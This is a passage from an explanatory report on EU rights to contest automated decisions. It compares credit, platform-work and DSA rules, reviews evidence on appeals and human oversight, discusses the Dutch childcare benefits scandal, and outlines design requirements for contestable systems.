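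This answers the objection as far as legal responsibility is concerned, but less fully for what happens inside the lender's office. A lender can still penalise officers whose overrides lead to bad loans, while wrong refusals usually go unnoticed. Officers therefore have good reason to follow the score, even if the interface lets them override it. "Necessary support" should include protection for reasonable overrides, and the Commission could usefully settle this point in its guidelines.

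The distinction also matters if the applicant complains to the market surveillance authority. A careless mistake by a well-trained officer may not breach the Act, whereas forty seconds per file suggests that the lender has broken Article 26(2).

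## Which other EU laws spell out the right to challenge more fully?

Three other EU laws give people a more detailed right to challenge particular kinds of decision than Article 22(3) of the GDPR does. The Consumer Credit Directive covers loans to consumers. The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms that remove posts or close accounts. No single law contains everything a usable right to challenge needs, but together the three contain most of it.

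| | Consumer Credit Directive | Platform Work Directive | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision that an automated system took or supported | A restriction on content, payments, service or an account, whether or not software imposed it |
| Reasons | An explanation on request | An explanation of any such decision, and written reasons for serious ones | A statement of reasons for the restriction |
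| Deadline | None for the review | Two weeks for a written reply | None in days for the platform; normally 90 days for an outside body |
| Who reviews | A human at the lender | The platform, under an article headed "Human review" | The platform, under the supervision of qualified staff |
| Remedy | A review, but no right to credit | Correction, or compensation if correction is impossible | Reversal if the complaint gives sufficient grounds |
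| Outside appeal | Out-of-court dispute resolution | Impartial dispute resolution | A certified body, whose decision does not bind the parties |

### The refused loan under the Consumer Credit Directive

The Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies to consumer loans but not to mortgages. In the Council of the EU's final text, Article 18(8) gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever their creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data".

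The word "involves" makes this right much broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. If a loan officer with real discretion reads the score of 390 and refuses the loan, the applicant probably loses her right to contest under the GDPR but keeps her right to a review under the directive. The directive also doesn't require her to show that the lender used an AI system.

Human intervention under Article 18(8) consists of three things that she can demand from the lender:

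- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to express her point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision

Legislators replaced the word "contest" with "request a review" in this paragraph, but the next paragraph requires a lender that refuses an application to tell the consumer "the procedure for contesting the decision". They probably saw little difference between the two terms. The lender must also tell the consumer that it used automated processing and that she has a right to human assessment. The GDPR does not expressly require a lender to tell people that they can contest a decision.

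Article 19 helps her challenge the false entry itself. If a credit database recorded that she had missed a loan payment, somebody had to inform her within 30 days, although the article does not specify who. She could then have disputed the entry before applying for the new loan. If the lender refuses her because of what it found in the database, it must tell her the result of its search, which database it used and which categories of data it took into account. Member states must also ensure that people can challenge a database's contents through a complaint procedure.

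The directive also gives her a standard for showing that the assessment was wrong. Article 18(3) requires the lender to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other finances, and to verify that information appropriately. A false record of a missed payment does not meet that standard. The lender's formula also ignores her expenses, so she could argue that the assessment was incomplete even if she had missed the payment.

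None of this guarantees her a loan. The directive bars lenders from giving credit to people who are unlikely to repay, but does not require them to lend to everyone else. Recital 56 adds that a review need not lead to credit. With a corrected score of 420, she would pass the lender's own test. The lender could still refuse her, but it would find a second refusal hard to explain.

Article 18 also sets no deadline for the review. If software alone refused her, the GDPR's normal one-month limit applies to her request under Article 22(3). If an officer made the decision, she has no fixed deadline. A member state could try to add one, but Article 42 forbids national rules that diverge from the directive's harmonised provisions. The state would have to argue that a deadline only completes a procedure the directive left open, and that argument seems reasonable.

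If the lender confirms the refusal, she can try the out-of-court procedures that member states must provide under Article 40. These cover disputes about rights and obligations "relating to credit agreements", so a lender might object that a refused applicant has no agreement. A court should reject this objection because people whose applications failed need a review most.

### A closed account under the Platform Work Directive

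The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets the most precise deadlines of the three laws. It covers automated systems that take *or support* decisions significantly affecting people who work through a platform, such as decisions about their pay, assignments or accounts.

Suppose a delivery platform's software flags a courier for fraud. Under Article 10(5), a human must decide whether to close the account. Article 11 then requires the platform to give the courier written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. The platform must also name a contact person who has the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts with the courier.

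The courier can ask the platform to review the decision. A representative, such as a union, can ask instead if national law or practice allows it. The platform must send a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. A message that only repeated "fraud detected" would not meet this standard. This law states the duty explicitly, while Sarra and Bayamlioğlu had to derive a similar one from the word "contest" in the GDPR.

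If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation for the damage. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

The platform must make this correction within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". Read literally, this means the original decision, so the deadline can pass before the platform has to reply to a request for review. If the platform closes the account on 1 March and the courier requests a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply but only until 15 March to correct its mistake. A court might instead count from the platform's decision on the review, but this would be a strained reading of the paragraph.

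Article 10 also protects the employees who oversee the system. They must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. The AI Act has no express protection of this kind. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how decisions made with its systems affect the people who work through it, and it must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

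If the dispute goes to court, the court must be able to order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. This would help workers in the position of the drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam. Data protection authorities enforce the data protection parts of these rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit.

Some self-employed people may have no right to this review. Article 11 excludes "business users" as defined in a 2019 EU regulation, a group that can include individuals who offer services to consumers through an online intermediary. Two couriers who do the same work might therefore have different rights if one is an employee and the other runs a business.

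### A removed post under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is a regulation and has applied in full since February 2024. It covers restrictions that a service imposes because it considers a user's content illegal or contrary to its terms, whether software or an employee made the decision. Users therefore don't have to argue about whether a human was meaningfully involved, which often decides whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

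When a platform removes a user's video, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires it to state the facts it relied on, the legal or contractual ground, whether it used automated means, and how the user can seek redress. The platform must send this statement by the time the restriction begins, provided it has the user's electronic contact details. The requirement does not apply to deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes.

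Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint contains sufficient grounds to consider that the video was neither illegal nor against the platform's terms.

The platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. But the article does not specify how closely anyone has to look at each complaint, so one employee might supervise thousands of answers drafted by a program.

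A dissatisfied user can take the dispute under Article 21 to an independent settlement body of their choice that a national authority has certified. The body must normally decide within 90 days, or within 180 if the dispute is highly complex. The process is free or nearly free for users. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless they manifestly acted in bad faith.

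The outside body cannot impose its decision, so a platform could lose and leave the video offline. The user may go to court at any stage, but for a single video this would rarely be worth the cost.

Micro and small enterprises must give reasons but are exempt from the rules on complaints and out-of-court settlement, unless they run a very large platform. Larger platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive, the median time they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. The GDPR and the AI Act do not require comparable figures on contested decisions.

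### What the GDPR and the AI Act leave out

Legislators could build most of a complete right to challenge from these three laws. The credit directive's right applies even when a human takes part in the decision. The platform directive requires written reasons and a reasoned reply within two weeks. The DSA adds a duty to reverse wrong decisions and low-cost access to an outside body.

The GDPR sets a deadline, but it does not expressly require the controller to answer the objection itself or to change a wrong decision, and it provides no specialised outside body to reconsider the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act provides only a right to an explanation.

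The three sector laws do not suspend the decision during a challenge either, so a courier could lose two or more weeks of income even if the platform replied on time.

### Have the two directives taken effect?

The EU's consumer credit directive, published in 2023, required member states to pass their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The European Commission announced on 20 November 2026 that the rules had taken effect (Πιτσιλλούδης, 2026, *Κανόνες της ΕΕ ενισχύουν την προστασία των καταναλωτών στις πιστώσεις*).

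Many states were late, however. In January 2026, the Commission sent formal letters opening proceedings against 23 states, including Ireland, because they had not reported complete national laws, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU unveils latest infringement package*. By 1 October, 16 of the 27 member states still had not done so, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). The Commission gave these 16, which included France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, two months to respond.

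Germany's new credit law has applied since 20 November 2026, according to *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, a guide by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Austria has also passed a law, but Spain missed that date, as Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported the next day.

The delays matter because an applicant turned down by a private bank in Spain cannot rely directly on Article 18(8) until Spain puts it into national law. Until then, a Spanish court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the applicant would still have her rights under the GDPR.

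Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. In July 2026, the EU's EUR-Lex database still listed the original text of November 2024 as the current version, so legislators had not moved the deadline by then. The Commission sent its first letters about the credit directive roughly two months after that directive's deadline for national laws, so a reliable count of the states that met the platform work deadline might appear in early 2027.

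### Should each sector have its own rules?

The main argument for sector rules is precision. Two weeks is a clear limit, whereas a platform and a courier could argue at length about what "undue delay" means. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, the platform directive comes close to a contestation *rule*, while Article 22(3) of the GDPR is only a *standard*.

Sector laws can also contain grounds on which a challenge can succeed. For example, a requirement to consider a person's income and expenses makes sense for a decision about a loan, but not for one about a video. When the European Commission proposed the credit directive, it argued that consumer credit raised its own data problems, such as lenders' use of alternative data sources and the transparency of machine-learning assessments. It wanted to address these problems without diverging from the GDPR.

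The main argument against sector rules is that they leave gaps. The loan applicant has a right to a review if she wants to buy a car on credit, but the same directive gives her none if she applies for a mortgage or borrows for a business. A courier who works through a platform gets written reasons, while a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software may have to rely on the GDPR, the AI Act and national law. People also have to work out which law covers their case and which authority enforces it before they can argue that a decision was wrong.

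Businesses also object to the cost. In *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the Austrian retail association Handelsverband welcomes protection against excessive debt but warns of expensive bureaucracy. Its warning is about the new credit rules in general, not the right to a review. A lender whose trained staff already review automated refusals under the GDPR should be able to have them review other refusals fairly cheaply, though this would take more of their time.

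The gaps are a weak reason to do without sector rules, since the GDPR still applies alongside them, but a better reason to improve the general law. Legislators required reasons for the decision and a way to have it reconsidered in areas as different as loans, delivery work and online videos. A general right could include at least a duty to answer each objection in writing, with a deadline that sector laws could shorten. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR did not include such a duty.

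## Do people use these rights, and does human review correct errors?

Few people seem to contest automated decisions under the GDPR, although the law does not require anyone to count these challenges. On social media, where users can appeal for free, people have appealed 165 million decisions and won 30% of the time. Experiments suggest that human reviewers do not reliably correct software's errors, particularly when they see only the information the software used. A successful challenge may change only one decision and leave the faulty system in use.

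### How many people contest automated decisions?

The most direct figures come from the European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 487a* (2019), which asked 27,524 people whether they had heard of six GDPR rights and whether they had used them. The survey took place in March 2019, ten months after the GDPR began to apply.

| Right | Had heard of it | Said they had used it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one's data | 65% | 18% |
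| Correction of wrong data | 61% | 16% |
| Objection to direct marketing | 59% | 24% |
| Deletion of one's data | 57% | 13% |
| Moving data to another provider | 50% | 13% |
| Having a say when decisions are automated | 41% | 8% |

The right to have a say in automated decisions came last in both columns, and the 8% figure for its use is probably still too high. It would mean that one person in twelve had used Article 22 within a year, when lawyers were still arguing about which decisions it covered. The survey's example was an algorithm that decides on a loan, so some people may have counted a phone call to their bank as using the right.

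The survey is also old, but people's general knowledge of the GDPR has grown only slowly since. In 2024, 72% had heard of the law and 40% knew what it was, according to *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), a summary by .PT, Portugal's internet domain registry. In 2019, the figures were 67% and 36%.

Some challenges may go unnoticed because people make them by using other data rights. The European Banking Federation, which lobbies for banks, told the Commission that most requests for access to data come from people already in a dispute with their bank (EBF, 2024). For example, a woman who is refused a loan might ask for her file, find a missed payment recorded in error and have it corrected. She would in practice have challenged the decision, but the bank would record only an access request and a correction.

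### Appeals on social media

Complaints under the DSA are much better documented. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

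Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It could accept about half of them and took 65 days on average to decide. Its experts compare the disputed content with the platform's own rules. When they could see the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
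|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform left up content that somebody had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The last row, which raises the average, covers complaints from users who want the platform to act against somebody else's post. The success rate was 52% for people who wanted their own content back and 35% for people who wanted their account back.

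In 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions, Appeals Centre Europe decided in the user's favour by default, without reviewing the case, because the platform did not send the content. Counting these as wins for users would raise their success rate to 88%, but nobody had examined whether the platform was right. Most of these default decisions concerned suspended accounts, and many users were frustrated to receive a favourable decision that did not settle anything.

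A favourable decision may also have no effect, because it does not bind the platform. Meta did restore a Czech photographer's artistic nude to Facebook in March 2026, about three months after the photographer filed the dispute. But platforms do not consistently report whether they carry out these decisions, so nobody can calculate how many of the 59% got what they asked for.

### Why loans and benefits are different

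A reversal rate covers only the decisions that people appeal. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100, 40 contest the refusal, as do 60 people who were rightly refused. A perfect reviewer would reverse 40% of the contested refusals, although only 10% of all refusals were wrong. The other 60 wrong refusals would remain uncorrected.

The reviewer's task also differs by type of decision. Someone who reviews a deleted post can usually check it against the platform's published rules. A loan officer has to predict whether a person will repay, and may need evidence from a creditor or an employer. Benefit decisions can depend on a family's income and living arrangements over several years.

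Incentives also differ between content moderation, lending and welfare. A platform can restore a video at almost no cost, while a lender that reverses a refusal risks losing the money it lends. A refused borrower may find it easier to try another lender than to argue, but a person who loses a benefit has no other welfare office to turn to and may lack the money or energy for a dispute. The DSA figures suggest that when complaining is free and the law requires an answer, people complain in large numbers and many of the complaints succeed. Because the incentives differ, the figures do not show that lenders or welfare agencies wrongly decide 30% or 50% of their cases.

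### Do human reviewers catch errors?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), the best-known sceptical review of the evidence, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions based "solely" on automation, some left the final decision to a human's discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" oversight. Green found that hardly any of these policies cited evidence that human oversight works, and that most research suggested it does not.

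People who supervise software sometimes follow bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. People also sometimes reject good advice. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

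In the studies that Green reviewed, automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers in the field, describes a later experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

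The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight by professionals who make such decisions for a living. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes the three-step experiment.

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which measured how well they would do a job. They also received a loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.
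2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and a "fair" model left them out.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

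The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without a model, they favoured women over men. This gap disappeared with the fair model, and they favoured men when they used the discriminatory model, which was strongly biased towards men. The discriminatory model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not remove their existing bias about nationality.

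The professionals often overrode the model. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Overriding the model neither removed its bias nor improved their results, and most of the professionals would have earned more by always following it.

This finding also matters for the legal test of meaningful involvement. If an officer almost always agrees with the software, that can raise doubts about whether the officer is meaningfully involved. But frequent disagreement is poor evidence of careful review, since the professionals in the experiment constantly disagreed with the model and still failed to correct its bias. An authority would have to look at which decisions the officer changed, and why.

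In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they represented their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override a model and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Both requests are reasonable because wrong refusals usually go unnoticed.

Adding up numbers, the task used in the experiment, is only a rough substitute for a job. The researchers also did not test their models on separate data, so the models may have been less accurate than they appeared. The experiment measured discrimination and did not test whether professionals notice a false entry in a file. In a study of hiring, Kaya and Bogers (2026) report that few tests yet compare the fairness of humans, AI and the two together.

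### When does review help?

Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help screen reports of child neglect and abuse. An evaluation cited by Green found that they overrode many of the score's errors. The staff knew what the caller had reported, which the score did not take into account. The professionals in the European experiment had no such advantage. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending, similarly considers human judgement most needed in ambiguous cases.

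The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses the conditions for good review. Operators need the power to override a decision without fear of repercussions, all the information necessary to evaluate it, and a clear interface, according to a law firm's summary (Fox Rothschild, *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems*, 2025). This guidance does not test whether such reviewers make fewer mistakes, but it fits the evidence. The Allegheny staff had useful information, and the interviewed professionals did not feel free to depart from their employers' guidelines. A later EDPS checklist (2026) adds that processing with a high risk to people's rights needs more formal and robust oversight than low-risk processing.

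Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) reports the EDPS's view that automated systems do not reliably pass difficult cases to a human, because most cannot accurately judge their own limits. In the loan example, the software has no basis for flagging the applicant's 390 points as doubtful, so an officer will see the case only if the applicant complains.

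The applicant's complaint also gives the officer new evidence, which participants in most oversight experiments do not have. Green concludes that human intervention after an automated decision is unlikely to produce better decisions in most settings, because people are bad at knowing when to override an algorithm. This conclusion seems right if the officer only rereads the same file. It is less convincing if the applicant sends a bank statement that proves she paid, because checking a fact is much easier than predicting better than a statistical model.

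If the applicant asks for leniency because her bank's systems were down, the officer must decide how much one late payment matters, and Green's evidence applies fully. The officer may be too strict, too generous, or more sympathetic to some applicants than to others. The case for human review is therefore strongest when people can supply facts the software lacked. Researchers have tested human review in such cases too rarely to say how many errors it would correct.

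### Does the chance to appeal make a decision seem fairer?

People may value an appeal even if it does not change the result. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose online loan application had failed. Each participant read one of 24 versions of the story. The versions differed in four ways:

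- whether the bank explained the refusal
- whether an employee checked decisions about which the software was unsure
- whether Kim could not appeal, could object and send more information, or could have a different person decide afresh
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday

The participants then rated the fairness of the procedure on seven criteria, such as whether Kim had a voice and whether the bank could correct a mistake. The chance to appeal clearly raised these ratings, accounting for 14% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.14). Both kinds of appeal raised the ratings by about the same amount.

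Human oversight had no detectable effect (less than 0.01), and in a further statistical test, the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. In an exploratory analysis, oversight seemed to make people doubt that the bank treated everybody consistently and without bias. Explanations made the information seem fairer (an effect of 0.22), but ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness ratings more strongly than ratings of the information did.

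If this result holds for real borrowers, a lender that wants applicants to feel fairly treated should offer an appeal instead of only advertising that an employee supervises the software. However, participants in this short online study judged someone else's loan refusal, and some still rated Kim's influence on the outcome as low when Kim could appeal. Yurrita and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

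People generally prefer a human reviewer to a second algorithm. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that this is partly because people want control over the outcome and expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review.

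That preference is understandable, but a reviewer who is easily influenced is not necessarily accurate. Such a reviewer might approve a loan that a persuasive applicant cannot repay and refuse a shy applicant with a good case. Neither study measured whether appeals led to correct decisions. Applicants could rate a lender as fair because it heard them politely, even if it then confirmed every refusal.

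### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Gaudeul and colleagues list the Dutch childcare benefits scandal among cases where automated systems contributed to discrimination. It is also the clearest European example of appeal routes that formally existed but failed for years.

The Dutch state pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. Until 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It ordered them, and many others who had made small mistakes, to repay the entire allowance. Many owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

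Software was only part of the cause. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications by risk, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents on their own initiative, for example because the parents used the same childminding agency.

The parents could file an objection with the tax authority, then go to court, then appeal to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. This process failed at several points.

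1. **Parents did not know what to dispute.** The authority asked them for evidence, often without specifying what was missing. It did not tell them about their risk score. The model did not even show the officials why it had given an application a high score, so they could not have passed the reason on.

2. **Reviewers applied the same harsh rule.** Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid all of their share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance, even if only a few hundred euros were missing. An official who carefully reviewed such a case would have confirmed the decision, because the calculation followed the rule.

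3. **The harm came before the answer.** The authority stopped payments first and often took far longer than the law allowed to decide on objections. Parents had to pay for childcare themselves in the meantime or give up work. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents whom it labelled as grossly negligent or fraudulent.

4. **Parents and courts lacked documents.** In some cases the authority withheld relevant papers, so a judge could not see how it had reached its decision.

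5. **The highest court supported the rule.** The Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing approach for years. It changed course only in October 2019, when it held that the law allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount.

In 2017 the national ombudsman had already found that the authority had treated 232 families in one group disproportionately harshly. The families still had to wait, and the full scale of the problem emerged mainly because a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament kept comparing cases and demanding documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed the government, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month.

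A right to human intervention would have done little for most of these parents, because humans were already involved. Most of all, the parents needed the rule to change. They also needed reasons specific enough to answer, an official with the power to depart from the rule, and payments that continued until someone had decided their objection.

### Correcting one case or the whole system

Critics argue that individual challenges cannot fix systematic errors. Suppose a supplier sends a lender false payment records for 1,000 customers, and the lender refuses them all loans. In the 2019 survey, 8% said they had used their right to contest a decision. If the same share of these customers contest the refusal and the lender corrects every contested case, 920 wrong refusals remain. Green adds that the people affected often lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, so the 80 who do are unlikely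 to be those who need it most.

A complaints procedure might even protect the faulty system, because the lender can point to 80 satisfied customers and keep buying the supplier's data. Green argues that human oversight policies already create this false sense of security.

The objection is right about isolated challenges, but a body that reviews many of them can find patterns. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, which suggests a problem with how platforms apply those rules. It has told the European Commission and national regulators how disputes can help identify such risks. Finding a pattern helps future users only if the platform changes its practice or a regulator makes it do so.

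People who contest decisions want this kind of support. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that they asked for help understanding a decision, help contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. It concludes that contesting a decision takes cooperation and that future work should support collective as well as individual action.

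A collective lawsuit can challenge an automated system itself instead of a single decision. In February 2020, civil society groups won a case in a court in The Hague over SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from many agencies to look for possible welfare fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was too opaque to check, and the government stopped using it. The groups did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular family, which would have been nearly impossible because people were not normally told that it had flagged them.

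Public protest achieved something similar in the United Kingdom in 2020, when an algorithm graded school leavers whose exams the government had cancelled. Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, discusses the case as an example of contestation. After students protested, the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days, so thousands of students did not have to appeal individually. Most people refused a loan would struggle to protest together, because they receive their decisions at different times and rarely know one another. They depend more on consumer organisations, which can sue over GDPR breaches under the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions.

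Audits can find errors that nobody has contested. An auditor can compare thousands of decisions and see, for instance, that foreign nationals face more checks than Dutch citizens with similar applications. The Dutch data protection authority investigated the tax authority's use of nationality, found it unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the agency €2.75 million in 2021, after the worst of the harm had been done.

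For this reason, Green would require public agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring the resulting decisions for bias, including those where a human overrode the system. A lender could start by adding files with known errors to its officers' ordinary work, counting how many errors the officers catch, and testing whether more time or better information raises that number.

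Such a test would not help the loan applicant in the running example, because only she and perhaps her creditor know about the false entry. Stopping a bad system also does not repair its past decisions. The Dutch government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but working out what each family had actually lost still meant examining their files one at a time, which took years.

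## How can a system be built so that its decisions can be contested?

A lender has to prepare for challenges before it refuses its first applicant. It cannot correct a refusal if nobody kept the data behind it, or if the only employee who reads complaints has no power to grant a loan. The GDPR and the AI Act leave much of this preparation to the lender and its software supplier. Schmude and colleagues found in expert interviews that legal texts do not translate directly into system requirements.

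### Six design requirements

| Requirement | Legal demand behind it | Challenge that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the inputs, model version and threshold | Explaining the procedure "actually applied" (Article 15 GDPR) | The applicant says an entry is false, but nobody can tell whether it counted against her |
| The ability to rerun the case with corrected data | Reconsidering the decision (Article 22 GDPR) | She proves that she paid, but nobody can tell whether she would have got the loan |
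| A stated rule that the output is meant to satisfy | Contesting the decision (Article 22 GDPR) | She argues that a bank's outage should not count, but there is no standard to judge this by |
| A channel for objections | Expressing her point of view (Article 22 GDPR) | She has a bank statement and nowhere to send it |
| A reviewer with time and authority | Human intervention (Article 22 GDPR) and support for overseers (Article 26 AI Act) | The officer believes her but cannot approve the loan |
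| A path from upheld challenges to the model and its data | Correcting a faulty system (Article 20 AI Act) | She wins, and the lender refuses the next customer for the same false reason |

The record has to include the cut-off score because lenders change their rules. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant when its cut-off is 400, then raises it to 430 a month later. She then proves that her file wrongly lists a missed payment, and an officer scores it again without the error. Her corrected score of 420 fails under the new cut-off but would have passed on the day of the refusal. If the lender kept only her data, the officer might wrongly conclude that the error made no difference.

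A retrained model causes the same problem. Aler Tubella and colleagues recommend version control, so that a reviewer can examine the algorithm as it was when it made the decision. They also recommend recording any outside facts that the rules depend on. For a lender, this could include whether the creditor had marked the missed payment as disputed. The AI Act's logging duties would not guarantee such a record for credit scoring.

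To rerun a case, the lender needs a working copy of the old model, not just its version number. Anyone can work through the formula in the loan example by hand, but a lender that uses a machine-learning model may depend on its supplier to keep old versions available, so it should cover this in the contract.

A channel for objections is useful only if people know about it and expect an answer. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how, and others thought nobody would respond. A good objection form would ask whether the applicant disputes a fact, the rule or how the rule was applied to her, because different people may have to handle each kind of objection.

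*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends assessing a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The criteria are meant for judging how far a human took part in the original decision, but they suit a later review just as well. An officer with the authority and training to approve a loan may still lack the capacity to consider it, for instance if they have only forty seconds per file.

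The path back to the model matters most when one error affects many people. Suppose each of the 1,000 customers with false records from the same supplier has one false missed payment on file. If the lender recorded where each entry came from, it can rerun all 1,000 files without the false entries after a single complaint. Each score rises by 30 points, so every refusal with a score between 370 and 399 becomes an approval. The lender could then reopen those cases without waiting for anyone else to complain.

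### Contestability by design

*Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) proposes treating the right to contest as a design problem. Almada identifies two weaknesses in a right to human intervention that people can use only after a decision. First, it is unclear how much human involvement in a decision stops the right from applying. Second, even where the right applies, people may lack the information to use it, and the reviewer may introduce new biases. Almada concludes that the means of contesting a decision must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

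At a minimum, a system should let "users and third parties" effectively seek human intervention, according to a passage quoted in *Designing for Contestation*. The University of Melbourne's *Challenging decisions made by algorithm* explains that Almada also wants the people a system is likely to affect to help design it. Borrowers who joined the lender's design meetings might have pointed out that payments sometimes fail because of a technical fault at a bank. The lender could then have added a field for excused payments. The meetings would not have prevented the false entry in one applicant's file, so she would still need a way to object afterwards.

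Sarra argues that contesting a decision involves more than asking for human intervention, and that the right to contest should also shape how systems are built. On this view, a system has to support an exchange of arguments, so stating the rule behind a decision and giving a reasoned reply to a challenge are as important as providing a contact form.

Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed the research on contestable AI and turned it into a design framework with five features and six practices. The features belong to the system and the procedures around it:

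| Feature | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second, independent system also scores the applicant, and an employee examines any disagreement |
| Interactive control | The officer can correct an entry or override the score |
| Explanations | The lender tells her which data and rules it used, and why it considers the decision right |
| Requests for human review | She, or a consumer body acting for her, can object and get an answer |
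| Tools for scrutiny | Outsiders can examine documentation on the model's design and performance |

The second system would help only if it used different data. If both systems took the missed payment from the same credit file, they would produce the same wrong answer.

The practices concern how an organisation develops and runs the system. Developers should anticipate harm before they start, let affected people argue with them about data and design choices, and test the system during development. After launch, the organisation should monitor the results, teach users about the system's limits and accept outside oversight. The framework treats successful appeals as feedback for improving the system. It also suggests publishing individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. This would help the 1,000 customers with false entries discover that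 they shared a problem.

However, appeals are an uneven source of feedback. If the lender retrained its model only on contested cases, the data would overrepresent customers with the time and confidence to complain. The lender should also look for errors in refusals that customers accepted.

The framework is based on a small number of academic papers, many of which propose measures that nobody had tested in practice. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) observed in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that researchers had still evaluated little of this knowledge with practitioners. The framework is a good checklist for a design team, but a lender that adopted all eleven items could not assume that it would correct more wrong refusals as a result.

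### Building in a justification

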